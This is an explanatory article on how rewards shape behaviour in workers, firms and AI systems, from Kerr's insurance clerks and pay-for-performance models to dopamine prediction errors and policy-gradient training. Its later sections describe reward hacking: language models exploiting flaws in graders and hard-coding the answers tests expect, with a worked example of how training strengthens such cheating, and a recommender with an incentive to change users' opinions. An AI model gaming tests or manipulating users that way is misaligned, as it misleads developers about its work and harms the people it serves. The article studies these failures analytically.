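# How agents respond to incentives: how rewards for outcomes change behaviour in people, organisations and AI systems

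## What an incentive is and how outcomes feed back into behaviour

An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on what a person, organisation or AI system does or brings about. Examples include a sales commission, a speeding fine, an exam grade and the score that a training program assigns to a chatbot's answer. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study incentives largely separately, but they keep finding that a reward strengthens whatever it depends on, which may not be what the person offering it wanted.

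In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of his 1975 paper, the management scholar Steven Kerr describes the health claims division of a large American insurance company. The company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained, but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet. The physician's statement often left unclear which of two operations the patient had undergone, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which the company also tracked. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

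The clerk in this story is the agent, the one who acts and receives the reward. A firm or a learning machine can also be an agent. The company is the principal, the party that wants something done and sets the reward. The goal is what the principal wants, in this case accurate payment. The count of complaints is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal and that the reward depends on.

The reward was the annual raise, which varied little with performance. Outstanding clerks, at most two per section, got 5 percent. Nearly everyone else got 4, and a clerk whose negligence might have led to dismissal elsewhere still got 3. Incentive strength is how much the reward changes when the measured result changes by one unit. Here it was so low that, by Kerr's account, many clerks were indifferent to the extra percentage point and tended to ignore even the pay-it-out rule. They did care about attendance,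 because three absences or late arrivals within six months cost them the whole raise. But the company counted each absence once, however many days it lasted, so a clerk on a second absence could avoid the risk of a third by staying away until the first was more than six months old. This is an example of gaming, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal.

Kerr's paper gives examples but does not measure how common such arrangements are. It also assumes that an observer can tell what the principal wants. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) replies that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. Kerr also accepts that some principals are getting the behaviour they want, whatever they say in public. So a gap between the announced goal and the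 rewarded behaviour is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that the principal made a mistake.

### The loop and where it breaks

Every incentive works through the same loop: the agent acts, the act has an outcome, someone or something measures the outcome, the measurement sets a reward, and the reward changes what the agent does later. Elster (2015) points out in *Reinforcement and selection* that an act's actual consequences can explain behaviour only when the act is repeated. Causes come before effects, so the consequences cannot explain the act that produced them, but they may help cause the agent to do it again and so explain a habit.

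Outcomes depend partly on luck, and when luck plays a large part, agents are rewarded for acts that did nothing to bring the outcome about. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who saw only those pairs might think the leaders were skilled. The economist Armen Alchian argues that it is the same mistake to credit a firm's survival for a century to skill without knowing how many firms started out.

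A measure can fail by leaving things out, as the complaint count left out overpayments. Such gaps tend to widen once a reward depends on the measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

A reward can be badly designed even when the outcome it depends on is measured accurately. Kerr's example is Broward County, Florida, where courts appointed three experts to examine elderly or disabled people whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Court-appointed attorneys earned $325 if their clients lost and $175 if they won. Of the 598 proceedings begun and finished in 1993, 570 ended in a ruling of incapacity, about 95 percent. Kerr plainly expects the reader to blame the fees, but the figure is only suggestive. He offers no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, and people may seldom start such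 proceedings unless the incapacity is already fairly clear.

The last step, from reward to later behaviour, can also fail. The agent may not notice the reward, may not want it, or may find a way of earning it that the principal never considered. Kerr notes that American rules let whistleblowers collect up to thirty percent of the amount of a fraud, with no stated limit, so an employee who discovers a small fraud can gain by letting it grow before reporting it. Kerr doesn't name anyone who did this, but argues that the rule rewards it.

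### Foresight, learning and selection

If the fees in Broward County did push up the number of incapacity rulings, they could have done so in different ways, and the count of 570 would look the same in each case. Examiners might have known the fee schedule and favoured the verdict that paid more. They might never have thought about money, but drifted towards the verdict that had earned them larger cheques in the past. Or no examiner might have changed at all, but those already inclined to find incapacity earned more and stayed on the court's list, while the others found better uses for their time.

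In foresight, one of three routes from reward to behaviour, the agent expects the reward and acts to get it. *Unconscious Economics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of video makers who earn more when their videos get more views, and who deliberately write vague, enticing titles because they know people click on them.

An agent becomes more likely to repeat an act that has been rewarded, whether or not it has worked out why. Elster gives the example of an infant who learns to cry because a parent picks it up when it cries. He writes that there is no reason to think the infant first notes the benefit and then cries at will to get it. Adults can learn in a similar way. The economist David Friedman, quoted in a reader's comment on *Unconscious Economics*, observes that a person who walks to work every day may find the shortest route by trial and error without knowing enough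 geometry to calculate it.

In selection, those who score well stay and spread, and no individual has to change. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call them farsighted. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed course. In the same way, Alchian argues, firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

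The travellers are a thought experiment, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated the same process in research. Their simulated laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results. More effort leads to fewer false positives but also fewer papers. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass their methods on to new laboratories, and older ones drop out. Over the generations, effort falls and the share of false findings among published results rises, even though no simulated scientist cheats or strategises. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report a version of the model rebuilt by a programmer who had not first seen the original code. The rebuild revealed a coding error that had hidden a temporary surge in replication studies, but the main conclusion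 held. A simulation like this shows that selection is enough to degrade methods, but it cannot show how much of the poor research in actual journals is due to selection.

Learning and selection are much alike. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that natural selection, the shaping of individual behaviour and the evolution of cultures all work through the same kind of causation. The practical difference is that learning changes an individual, while selection changes which individuals are present.

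### Why the route matters

Incentives can work through foresight only if the agent knows the reward rule or can guess it. Learning and selection can work without that knowledge, as long as behaviour varies and some variants are rewarded more than others. Keeping a bonus formula secret therefore makes deliberate gaming harder, but people can still drift towards whatever has been rewarded, and high scorers can still be promoted.

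For the same reason, good intentions protect less against the effects of incentives than one might expect. *Unconscious Economics* takes up the objection that most people are not schemers and would go on making honest videos or selling honestly. Even if they do, if the colleagues who exaggerate sell more, they gain standing and money, and in time they choose the workplace's policies, perhaps quite sincerely. The essay gives no data on how often this happens, and it suggests but does not demonstrate that selection matters more than conscious motive. The simulated laboratories show, though, that the logic holds without any schemers.

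The route also affects what happens in unfamiliar circumstances. An agent with foresight can do something for the first time because a reward is on offer, whereas in learning, reward can strengthen an act only after it has occurred by accident or exploration. An agent that understands why an act is rewarded can also drop it when the rewards stop, while a habit built up by reward may continue. According to another LessWrong essay, *Optimisation*, behaviour based on prediction adapts to new conditions within the limits of the agent's understanding, while selected behaviour tends to transfer poorly and can reliably reach a result without any intention to reach it. The essay adds that most real cases are mixtures. Human beings are an obvious example, since their capacity for foresight is itself a product of natural selection.

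### Reinforcement learning, policies and graders

Engineers deliberately build the learning route into machines. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the manual for a training service that the company is now winding down, describes this cycle for a language model. The model receives a question and produces several answers. A grader scores each one. In this service the grader is a program or another model, though in other kinds of training it can be a person. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Repeated over many questions, the cycle shapes the model's policy, which is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions. Here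 the policy is the neural network itself.

In the manual's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security. Half the reward depends on whether the model's verdict (yes, no or needs review) exactly matches a reference answer. The other half comes from a second model, which scores the written explanation between 0 and 1. One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The company's policy document does not mention it, so the correct verdict is "needs review". If the model says yes and asserts that the company encrypts this data, the verdict earns 0 and the explanation earns 0.5 on the manual's scale, for a total reward of 0.25. A careful answer can earn 1. The model isn't told what it got wrong, but over many rounds it gives the confident answer less often.

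All the weak links in the claims division also appear in AI training. A lucky guess can earn full marks despite bad reasoning, and OpenAI advises customers to design tasks whose answers are hard to guess. Measurement can fail over small details. According to OpenAI's companion guide, *Graders*, a grader that requires an exact match can penalise a model for writing 1 where the reference has 1.0, or for abbreviating the name of a state. If every answer gets the lowest possible score, or every answer gets the highest, the model can't learn from the scores, much as the clerks had little reason to improve when nearly everyone got a 4 percent raise. A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the grader, earning high scores from the grading model for work that human experts rate poorly. This is reward hacking, the AI counterpart of gaming, in which a system earns high reward without doing what the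 designer intended.

Gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network by many small adjustments to its weights, seems closer to learning than to selection, because each round produces one altered model rather than a group of survivors. Some would call all these feedback processes selection, and *Optimisation* does so for gradient descent. One commenter objects that gradient descent involves no population and no culling. Another replies that one can picture all the possible small adjustments as competing with each other. The dispute is partly about what counts as selection.

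### How people differ from trained systems

People mostly have their own interests and preferences before a principal offers them an incentive, so the principal has to bargain with them. The claims clerk perhaps had a family and a view about honest work long before the insurance company offered a raise, and could ignore the raise or resign. Kerr grants that some employees will care about doing their jobs well without any formal reward, and describes the principal in that case as "only a fortunate bystander".

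In a trained system, reward helps create the dispositions that it acts on. A language model enters reinforcement learning with dispositions from earlier training on text, but it has no outside job to go to, and each round of reward changes what it is inclined to do next. The clerk can want a raise, whereas reward in reinforcement learning is a number used to adjust the model's weights, and the adjustment works whether or not the model represents that number or aims at it. Some systems may still come to choose actions based on beliefs about what the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Only evidence about particular systems can show whether they do.

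Trained systems also raise the question of what is responding to the incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, which is stricter than "whatever acts and receives the reward". In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right, but the floor is icy and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change, even if only from repeated trials, goes left.

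A thermostat fails this test. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights no longer change. Current language models can often adjust to a new rule if their instructions spell it out. Without such instructions, a finished model keeps giving the answers that the old grader rewarded until someone trains it again, whereas a clerk who hears that overpayments now count against the raise can start checking claims the next day.

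## Acting with the reward in view: effort, risk and pay

A clerk who starts checking claims on hearing of a new pay rule is acting with foresight. Economists usually model such a person as knowing the rule, weighing the extra pay against the trouble of earning it, and picking the best option. The model leaves out habit, pride and misunderstanding, but it gives a definite answer to the question of how strongly principals should tie pay to results that depend partly on luck.

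### One task and one noisy measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model in which pay rises in a straight line with measured results. In its simplest form, the agent has one task and chooses how much effort, e, to put in. Effort costs the agent c·e²/2 in money terms, so each further unit costs more than the last. Output equals e plus noise, which has mean zero and variance s² and represents everything else that affects the result, such as the weather, a slow market or a miscount. The principal sees output but not effort, and pays a fixed sum, a, plus b for each unit of output. The rate b is the strength of the incentive.

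The agent dislikes risk to a degree r. The model assumes an exponential curve for how the agent values money and a normal distribution for the noise. Under those assumptions, risky pay is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. Because b multiplies the noise, the variance of pay is b²·s², and the whole bargain is worth this much to the agent:

a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s²/2

One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs c·e. The agent stops where the two are equal, which gives e = b/c. Neither the fixed sum nor the noise appears in this formula. In this model, a bigger salary can therefore attract people to the job but can't make them work harder. At a given rate, a noisier measure makes the agent worse off without changing their effort.

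The principal, who is indifferent to risk, keeps output minus pay, on average e − a − b·e. When the gains of the two sides are added together, the payments between them cancel:

e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s²/2

The principal can adjust a until the agent is only just willing to take the job, and therefore does best by making this total as large as possible. Putting b/c in place of e turns the total into b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·s²/2. At the maximum, a small change in b makes no difference, so 1/c − b/c − r·b·s² = 0. Rearranged, this is

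b = 1/(1 + r·c·s²)

For an agent with r = 2 and c = 1, if the noise has variance 0.5, the best b is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the agent supplies 0.5 units of effort. If the variance is 2, the best b falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and so does effort. If the principal ignored the noise and paid the agent the full value of every unit (b = 1), the agent would supply 1 unit of effort and produce 1 on average. With a variance of 0.5, the effort would cost 0.5 and the risk another 0.5, leaving no net gain. With a variance of 2, the principal and agent would have a combined loss of 1.5.

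So noisy results call for weaker rewards, because the principal must pay a higher fixed sum to make up for the agent's exposure to luck, or people will turn the job down. If the agent's alternative is worth nothing, the best fixed sum in the example rises from 0 to 0.06 as the variance goes from 0.5 to 2. An agent who did not mind risk (r = 0) should get b = 1 and in effect buy the job from the principal. Rewards should also be weaker when the cost parameter c is high, because effort then barely responds to pay and there is little point in making the agent carry the risk.

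In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an agent who works continuously through the period and can watch the results accumulate. They showed that, under their assumptions, the best contract is a linear function of the final total alone, so restricting pay to a straight line is not arbitrary in this case. A bonus for passing a threshold, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to ease off after passing it.

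### When another measure helps

If noise makes incentives expensive, a principal should look for ways to remove it. Under Bengt Holmstrom's informativeness principle, from *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), pay should depend on an additional measure if, and only if, it carries information about the agent's effort that the measures already in the contract don't.

An extra measure can help even if the agent can't affect it. Suppose a salesperson's results depend on effort and on the state of the market. Sales in neighbouring districts indicate how the market did, so a good year is weaker evidence of hard work if the neighbours had one too. Suppose also that the noise in the salesperson's results has variance 2, as above, and that the neighbours' figures account for three quarters of it. If the contract subtracts that part, the remaining variance is 0.5, the best b rises from 0.2 to 0.5,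 and the joint gain rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Tying pay to a measure unrelated to effort or noise, such as a coin toss, would only add risk.

In the single-task model, more information never hurts the principal, who can ignore it. But the model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that effort goes into one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote their 1991 paper largely because employers offer much weaker incentives than the single-task theory implies. They attributed this to jobs in which rewarding measurable work draws attention away from work that can't be measured.

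### Evidence that pay changes effort

The Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company, replaces car windshields, a job that fits the model unusually well because installed windshields are easy to count. Its chief executive, John Barlow, suspected that installers had time to spare. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes his calculation that a windshield takes an hour to fit, yet installers who were paid for eight hours spent only two and a half of them fitting windshields.

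During 1994 and 1995, under new management, Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, which paid them for each unit installed. Under the plan described in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996), installers whose piece-rate earnings fell below a guaranteed wage, set at about the old level, received the guaranteed wage instead. Installers who could not expect to earn more than the guarantee therefore gained nothing by working slightly harder, while those who could now had a reason to do more than the minimum the hourly job had required.

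With the floor in place, the job was exactly as attractive as before to the least able installers, while the most able could earn more than other employers would pay them for the same skill. Lazear's theory therefore predicts higher average output, a more able workforce and wider differences in output between installers.

The data matched all of these predictions. In the 1996 working paper, Lazear estimated the gain at between 20 and 36 percent of output, depending on what the comparison held constant. In the version published in 2000, which covers about 3,000 workers over 19 months, he reported a 44 percent rise in output per worker. According to Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021), about half of the published gain came from installers working harder and half from the company attracting and keeping more productive people. Absences also fell, and Lazear estimated in the working paper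 that workers received about half the value of their own productivity increase as higher pay.

The formula e = b/c covers only the half that came from effort. The other half came from a form of selection in which installers could compare the new terms with other jobs and decide where to work, unlike the blind selection in Alchian's example of travellers from Chicago. A principal who tested a piece rate on the existing staff for a month would miss most of that half. An economist who compared piece-rate firms with hourly firms would make the opposite mistake of crediting the pay scheme with effort that came from having different workers.

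Lazear went too far in concluding that the data "unambiguously refuted" claims that payment can lower output. The data show only that payment didn't lower output at one company, in a job whose product was easy to count. Elsewhere in the paper he is more careful, and argues that firms still paying by the hour presumably gain something from it, such as better quality or cheaper monitoring.

Safelite changed one pay scheme, so its records can't show how money compares with other ways of motivating people. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, tested 18 treatments on a single task. They recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to alternate between pressing "a" and "b" as fast as they could for ten minutes. Everyone got a flat dollar. What else they were offered depended on their treatment, which was assigned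 at random. Each treatment had about 550 people.

| Offer on top of the flat dollar | Average points scored |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| An unconditional gift of 40 cents | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| A 1 percent chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
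| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

Paying for points at a rate of 1 cent raised scores by a third, but multiplying that rate by ten added only another 7 percent. The one-task model's quadratic cost of effort fits this poorly, because it implies that ten times the rate should produce ten times the effort. DellaVigna and Pope kept the assumption that people weigh reward against effort, but used a much steeper cost curve, on which going faster soon becomes nearly impossible. They also added a term for whatever makes people press keys for no extra money. Fitted to the scores at 0, 1 and 10 cents, the revised model predicted 2,116 points at 4 cents, within 16 of the actual result.

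Comparing participants with others, or telling them that the task mattered, raised scores by 15 to 21 percent at no cost. Every performance payment, even the smallest, raised scores by more. Participants who could earn a bonus for reaching 2,000 points clustered at or just above that mark. Effort in these treatments also fell noticeably in the last three minutes, which is consistent with people easing off after passing a threshold.

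Before anyone had seen the full results, DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the scores at 0, 1 and 10 cents and asked them to forecast the other fifteen. On average the experts did well, and they ranked the six treatments without personal performance pay in exactly the right order. Their biggest mistake was about the payment of 1 cent per 1,000 points. They expected such a small payment to discourage people, an effect called crowding out that some earlier experiments had found, and forecast a score about 12 percent below what the cost curve implied. The actual score was within ten points of the curve. However, ten minutes of key-pressing for strangers is a narrow test, because participants had little attachment to the task that payment could weaken, and a computer counted their output perfectly.

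### The elusive trade-off between risk and pay

These studies support the claim that agents respond to incentives. They don't test the claim that principals should weaken incentives when results are noisy, and evidence from actual contracts fits that claim poorly. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected the studies available at the time. Of eleven on executives and stock options, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecropping, in which a farmer keeps part of the crop and gives the rest to the landowner, found that farmers kept a larger share where returns were more variable. Companies also seemed, if anything, more likely to franchise outlets in riskier markets, even though franchisees' income depends far more on results than the pay of managers in company-owned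 stores does.

Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty changes the job as well as how well performance can be measured. He imagines a construction firm with projects in Canada and Armenia. In Canada headquarters knows how to do business, so it tells the manager what to do, checks that it gets done, and pays a salary. In Armenia it doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit, which is the only useful check on those decisions.

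Delegating to a manager and paying for results becomes more worthwhile as uncertainty grows. Suppose the manager can pursue either of two projects that look identical from headquarters, and that their payoffs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If headquarters picks one blindly, it can expect the average payoff. A manager who sees both payoffs and picks the better one can expect σ/√π more, or about 0.56σ. This gain rises with uncertainty, and once it exceeds the extra cost of measuring output, the firm should delegate and pay for results. *Uncertainty, Risk, and Incentives* gives another reason for the same pattern, supported by data on executives. Investors who are unsure how profitable a firm is may offer its manager stronger incentives because the extra effort helps them learn its profitability sooner.

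Who ends up in which job can also hide the trade-off. If people who tolerate risk well take the riskiest contracts, strong incentives and high risk will appear together even if every principal follows the formula. Prendergast cites one study of sharecropping that corrected for this matching. As the standard theory would predict, it found that wealthier farmers, who can better afford a bad harvest, were more likely to rent land outright and carry the whole risk.

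Laboratory experiments can hold the job fixed and change only the noise. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019), in *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*, found that people in the role of principal lowered the piece rate as risk rose and offered a positive fixed wage instead. Corgnet and Hernan-Gonzalez (2019), in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, found the same shift towards fixed pay, but their agents produced substantially more under noisy conditions, even though they earned less per unit. The formula e = b/c implies that a lower piece rate reduces effort. The trade-off therefore seems real, but it is one consideration among several and a poor guide to which jobs will carry strong incentives. Anyone using the formula for b to set pay should also ask who decides what the agent works on.

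### Reading incentives from a graph

The pay model assumes that the principal knows how the agent can affect the result. In a more complicated setting, the harder problem may be noticing all the ways an agent could raise its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, approach this problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, another is its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent can observe that fact before choosing. Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system trained to maximise an objective would do.

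A variable has value of information if seeing it before a decision could improve the outcome. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and has to decide whether to turn on the sprinkler. The weather forecast has value of information because he can use it to predict the weather, which affects the grass. Knowing whether the newspaper has arrived would not help him. In a graph, the test is whether the variable still carries information about the utility once the agent's other observations and its decision are known. Holmstrom's principle has the same structure, except that there the principal wants information about how hard the agent worked.

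Mr Jones would also like to control the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. His behaviour is best predicted from the variables he can influence and would benefit from influencing. Everitt and colleagues say that he has an instrumental control incentive on such variables. They prove that a graph allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the variable and on to the utility, as one does through the grass but not through the weather.

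The same test exposes a problem with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts it chooses affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The posts also change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on later. The system may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, although nobody asked it to.

As an invented example, suppose a user would click on 30 out of 100 calm posts and 25 out of 100 inflammatory ones. Calm posts leave the user's opinions unchanged, but repeated exposure to inflammatory posts changes them, and the user then clicks on 40 out of 100 inflammatory posts. A system that maximises actual clicks therefore shows inflammatory posts, since they get 40 clicks rather than 30, and 15 of those 40 result from the change in opinions. Without that change, the system would have shown calm posts, which get 30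 clicks rather than 25.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the example, the inflammatory feed then scores 25 and the calm one 30, so the system picks the calm feed. The system is still rewarded for finding posts the user likes. Changing the user's opinions no longer raises its score, though it might still change them by accident. The remedy also depends on good predictions. If the separate model learns from users whose opinions have already shifted, its predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

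This kind of graph shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. If the altered user clicked on only 28 inflammatory posts out of 100, the calm feed would be best, but the graph would have the same arrows. The analyst also has to know the arrows in advance, which is easier for a system's own objective than for human opinions. Finally, the basic test assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. An opponent who learns that an agent has better information may act more cautiously, and the agent may end up worse off for having it.

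The most important limit is that the theorems describe optimal agents. Real agents may miss an opportunity, misjudge it or find the calculation too difficult. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, says perfect rationality is a useful assumption but often describes real agents poorly, and models agents that balance reward against the mental effort of departing from prior beliefs and habits. Some related results tolerate small errors. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt nearly optimally to every local change in their environment. It shows that such an agent must contain an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Adapting nearly optimally to every local change is a demanding condition, and the theorem concerns what the agent knows rather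 than which incentives it will act on.

A stated reward may not change how current language models behave. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models 240 times in all on 60 tasks with checkable answers, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at nearly five times the cost. An optimal agent would also ignore a promised reward that changed nothing about its situation, so the null result doesn't prove that the models are irrational. The recommender can fail to respond to an incentive for a different reason. If it has never shown anyone inflammatory posts for long enough to shift their opinions, it has no record of the extra clicks to learn from, even though the diagram includes that path.

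## Learning and selection: change without foresight

An agent without foresight can respond only to rewards that it or others like it have already received. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat worked a latch or pulled a loop. The cats scrambled about until they made the right movement by accident, and over repeated trials they made it sooner. Thorndike drew from this his law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought it satisfaction in a given situation, and less likely to repeat whatever brought it discomfort.

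Nobody can observe a cat's satisfaction directly, so later psychologists spoke of reinforcement, which means only that the behaviour becomes more frequent. That makes the law true by definition, unless the experimenter can predict what will act as a reinforcer.

### Learning from surprise

The law of effect leaves open how much an animal learns from each reward. If food always follows a light, a rat comes to expect food when the light goes on. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) credit this effect, called blocking, with ruling out the idea that animals link any two things that occur close together.

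The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972. If V is the reward an animal expects and R the reward it gets, then after each trial

new V = V + α(R − V)

The difference R − V is the reward prediction error. The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of this error that is added to V on each trial. If α is 0.2 and the reward is always 1, V goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, in ever smaller steps. Once training with the light has brought V up to 1, the error is zero, so nothing is learned about the sound.

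Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched an error of this kind to recordings from single neurons in monkeys. The neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers had already linked to reward. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

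To explain the shift from juice to light, Schultz and colleagues used a version of the error that applies from moment to moment:

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this moment, and V(now) and V(next) are the future rewards the animal expects at this moment and at the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1. When the light comes on, the expectation jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the animal expects nothing further, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons' burst, lack of response and dip follow the same pattern.

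Recordings can't show that the signal causes learning, but a later experiment on rats came close. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated dopamine neurons, the rats then learned about a cue even though blocking would normally have prevented this. Other findings fit this account less well. Only 55 to 80 percent of the neurons in the original recordings showed the signal, and some dopamine pathways carry signals that don't look like errors at all. Animals also learn some things without any reward, such as associations they come across while exploring freely.

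Researchers still disagree about how brains compute what to learn from a reward, but this dispute doesn't undermine the evidence that surprising rewards change behaviour. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards, so fitting more rewards into an hour teaches them no more overall. That contradicts models in which every trial adds a fixed amount of learning. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) keeps to the standard account.

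### The policy gradient

With AI systems nobody has to infer the learning rule from recordings, because engineers write it. The basic version, called REINFORCE, is

new θ = θ + α · (R − V) · d log π(a|s)/dθ

Here θ is a weight in the network, s is the situation (a coding task, say) and a is the action the model took. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action in that situation. R is the reward, α is again the learning rate, and V is a baseline, often the average reward on the same task. The last factor is a derivative, which measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of the action's probability. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. A network with billions of weights has one such derivative for each weight.

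Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly, which earns 0.3 on average, or hard-code the answers that the tests expect, which always earns 1. Researchers have measured cheating of this sort in real models. Let a single parameter θ set the probability of hard-coding, p, through the standard S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). For this curve, the last factor in the rule is 1 − p when the model hard-codes and −p when it solves the task honestly. Weighting each case by how often it happens, the average push on θ is

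p × (1 − p) × 1 + (1 − p) × (−p) × 0.3 = p(1 − p) × 0.7

The baseline drops out of the average, and its use is to make individual updates less erratic.

At p = 0 the gradient is 0, however large the reward for hard-coding, because the model never does what the reward would strengthen. The gradient is about 0.007 at p = 0.01 and 0.175 at p = 0.5, about 25 times larger. If each update changes θ by exactly the gradient, the rate of hard-coding takes about 74 updates to rise from 1 to 2 percent, but only about 20 to rise from 10 to 50 percent. A developer who checked the model during the early, slow phase would see little change. Practical training methods often rescale their updates, which can shorten this phase.

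Neural networks rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but a training run samples a limited number of answers. If the chance of hard-coding is one in a million, a run of 10,000 answers has about a 1 percent chance of including it at least once. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, suggests that many current models never learn some reward hacks that would have earned high reward, because they never produced them during training.

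A model's initial behaviour affects what it learns, even when rewards are equal. If two answers earn the same reward but the model gives one more often, the policy gradient widens the gap. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this "rich-get-richer" behaviour. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise finds that a model's final behaviour can depend on which strategies it happened to explore first.

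The single-parameter example leaves out that a real model uses the same weights for many tasks. How far a rewarded mistake spreads therefore depends on its reward in other tasks, as well as in the task where it first appeared. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication questions with a faulty grader, which accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each question. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 percent of rewarded answers were wrong. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5 percent, because each wrong answer earned nothing on the other 63 questions. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16 percent on average, but the runs varied too much to show a clear rise. With larger updates, it rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

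### Credit for everything on the way

An AI agent repairing a program may take hundreds of steps before it gets any reward. It then has to work out which of those steps led to the reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook whose guest says "great dinner!" The cook can't tell from this what to repeat, but would know if the guest had praised the seasoning.

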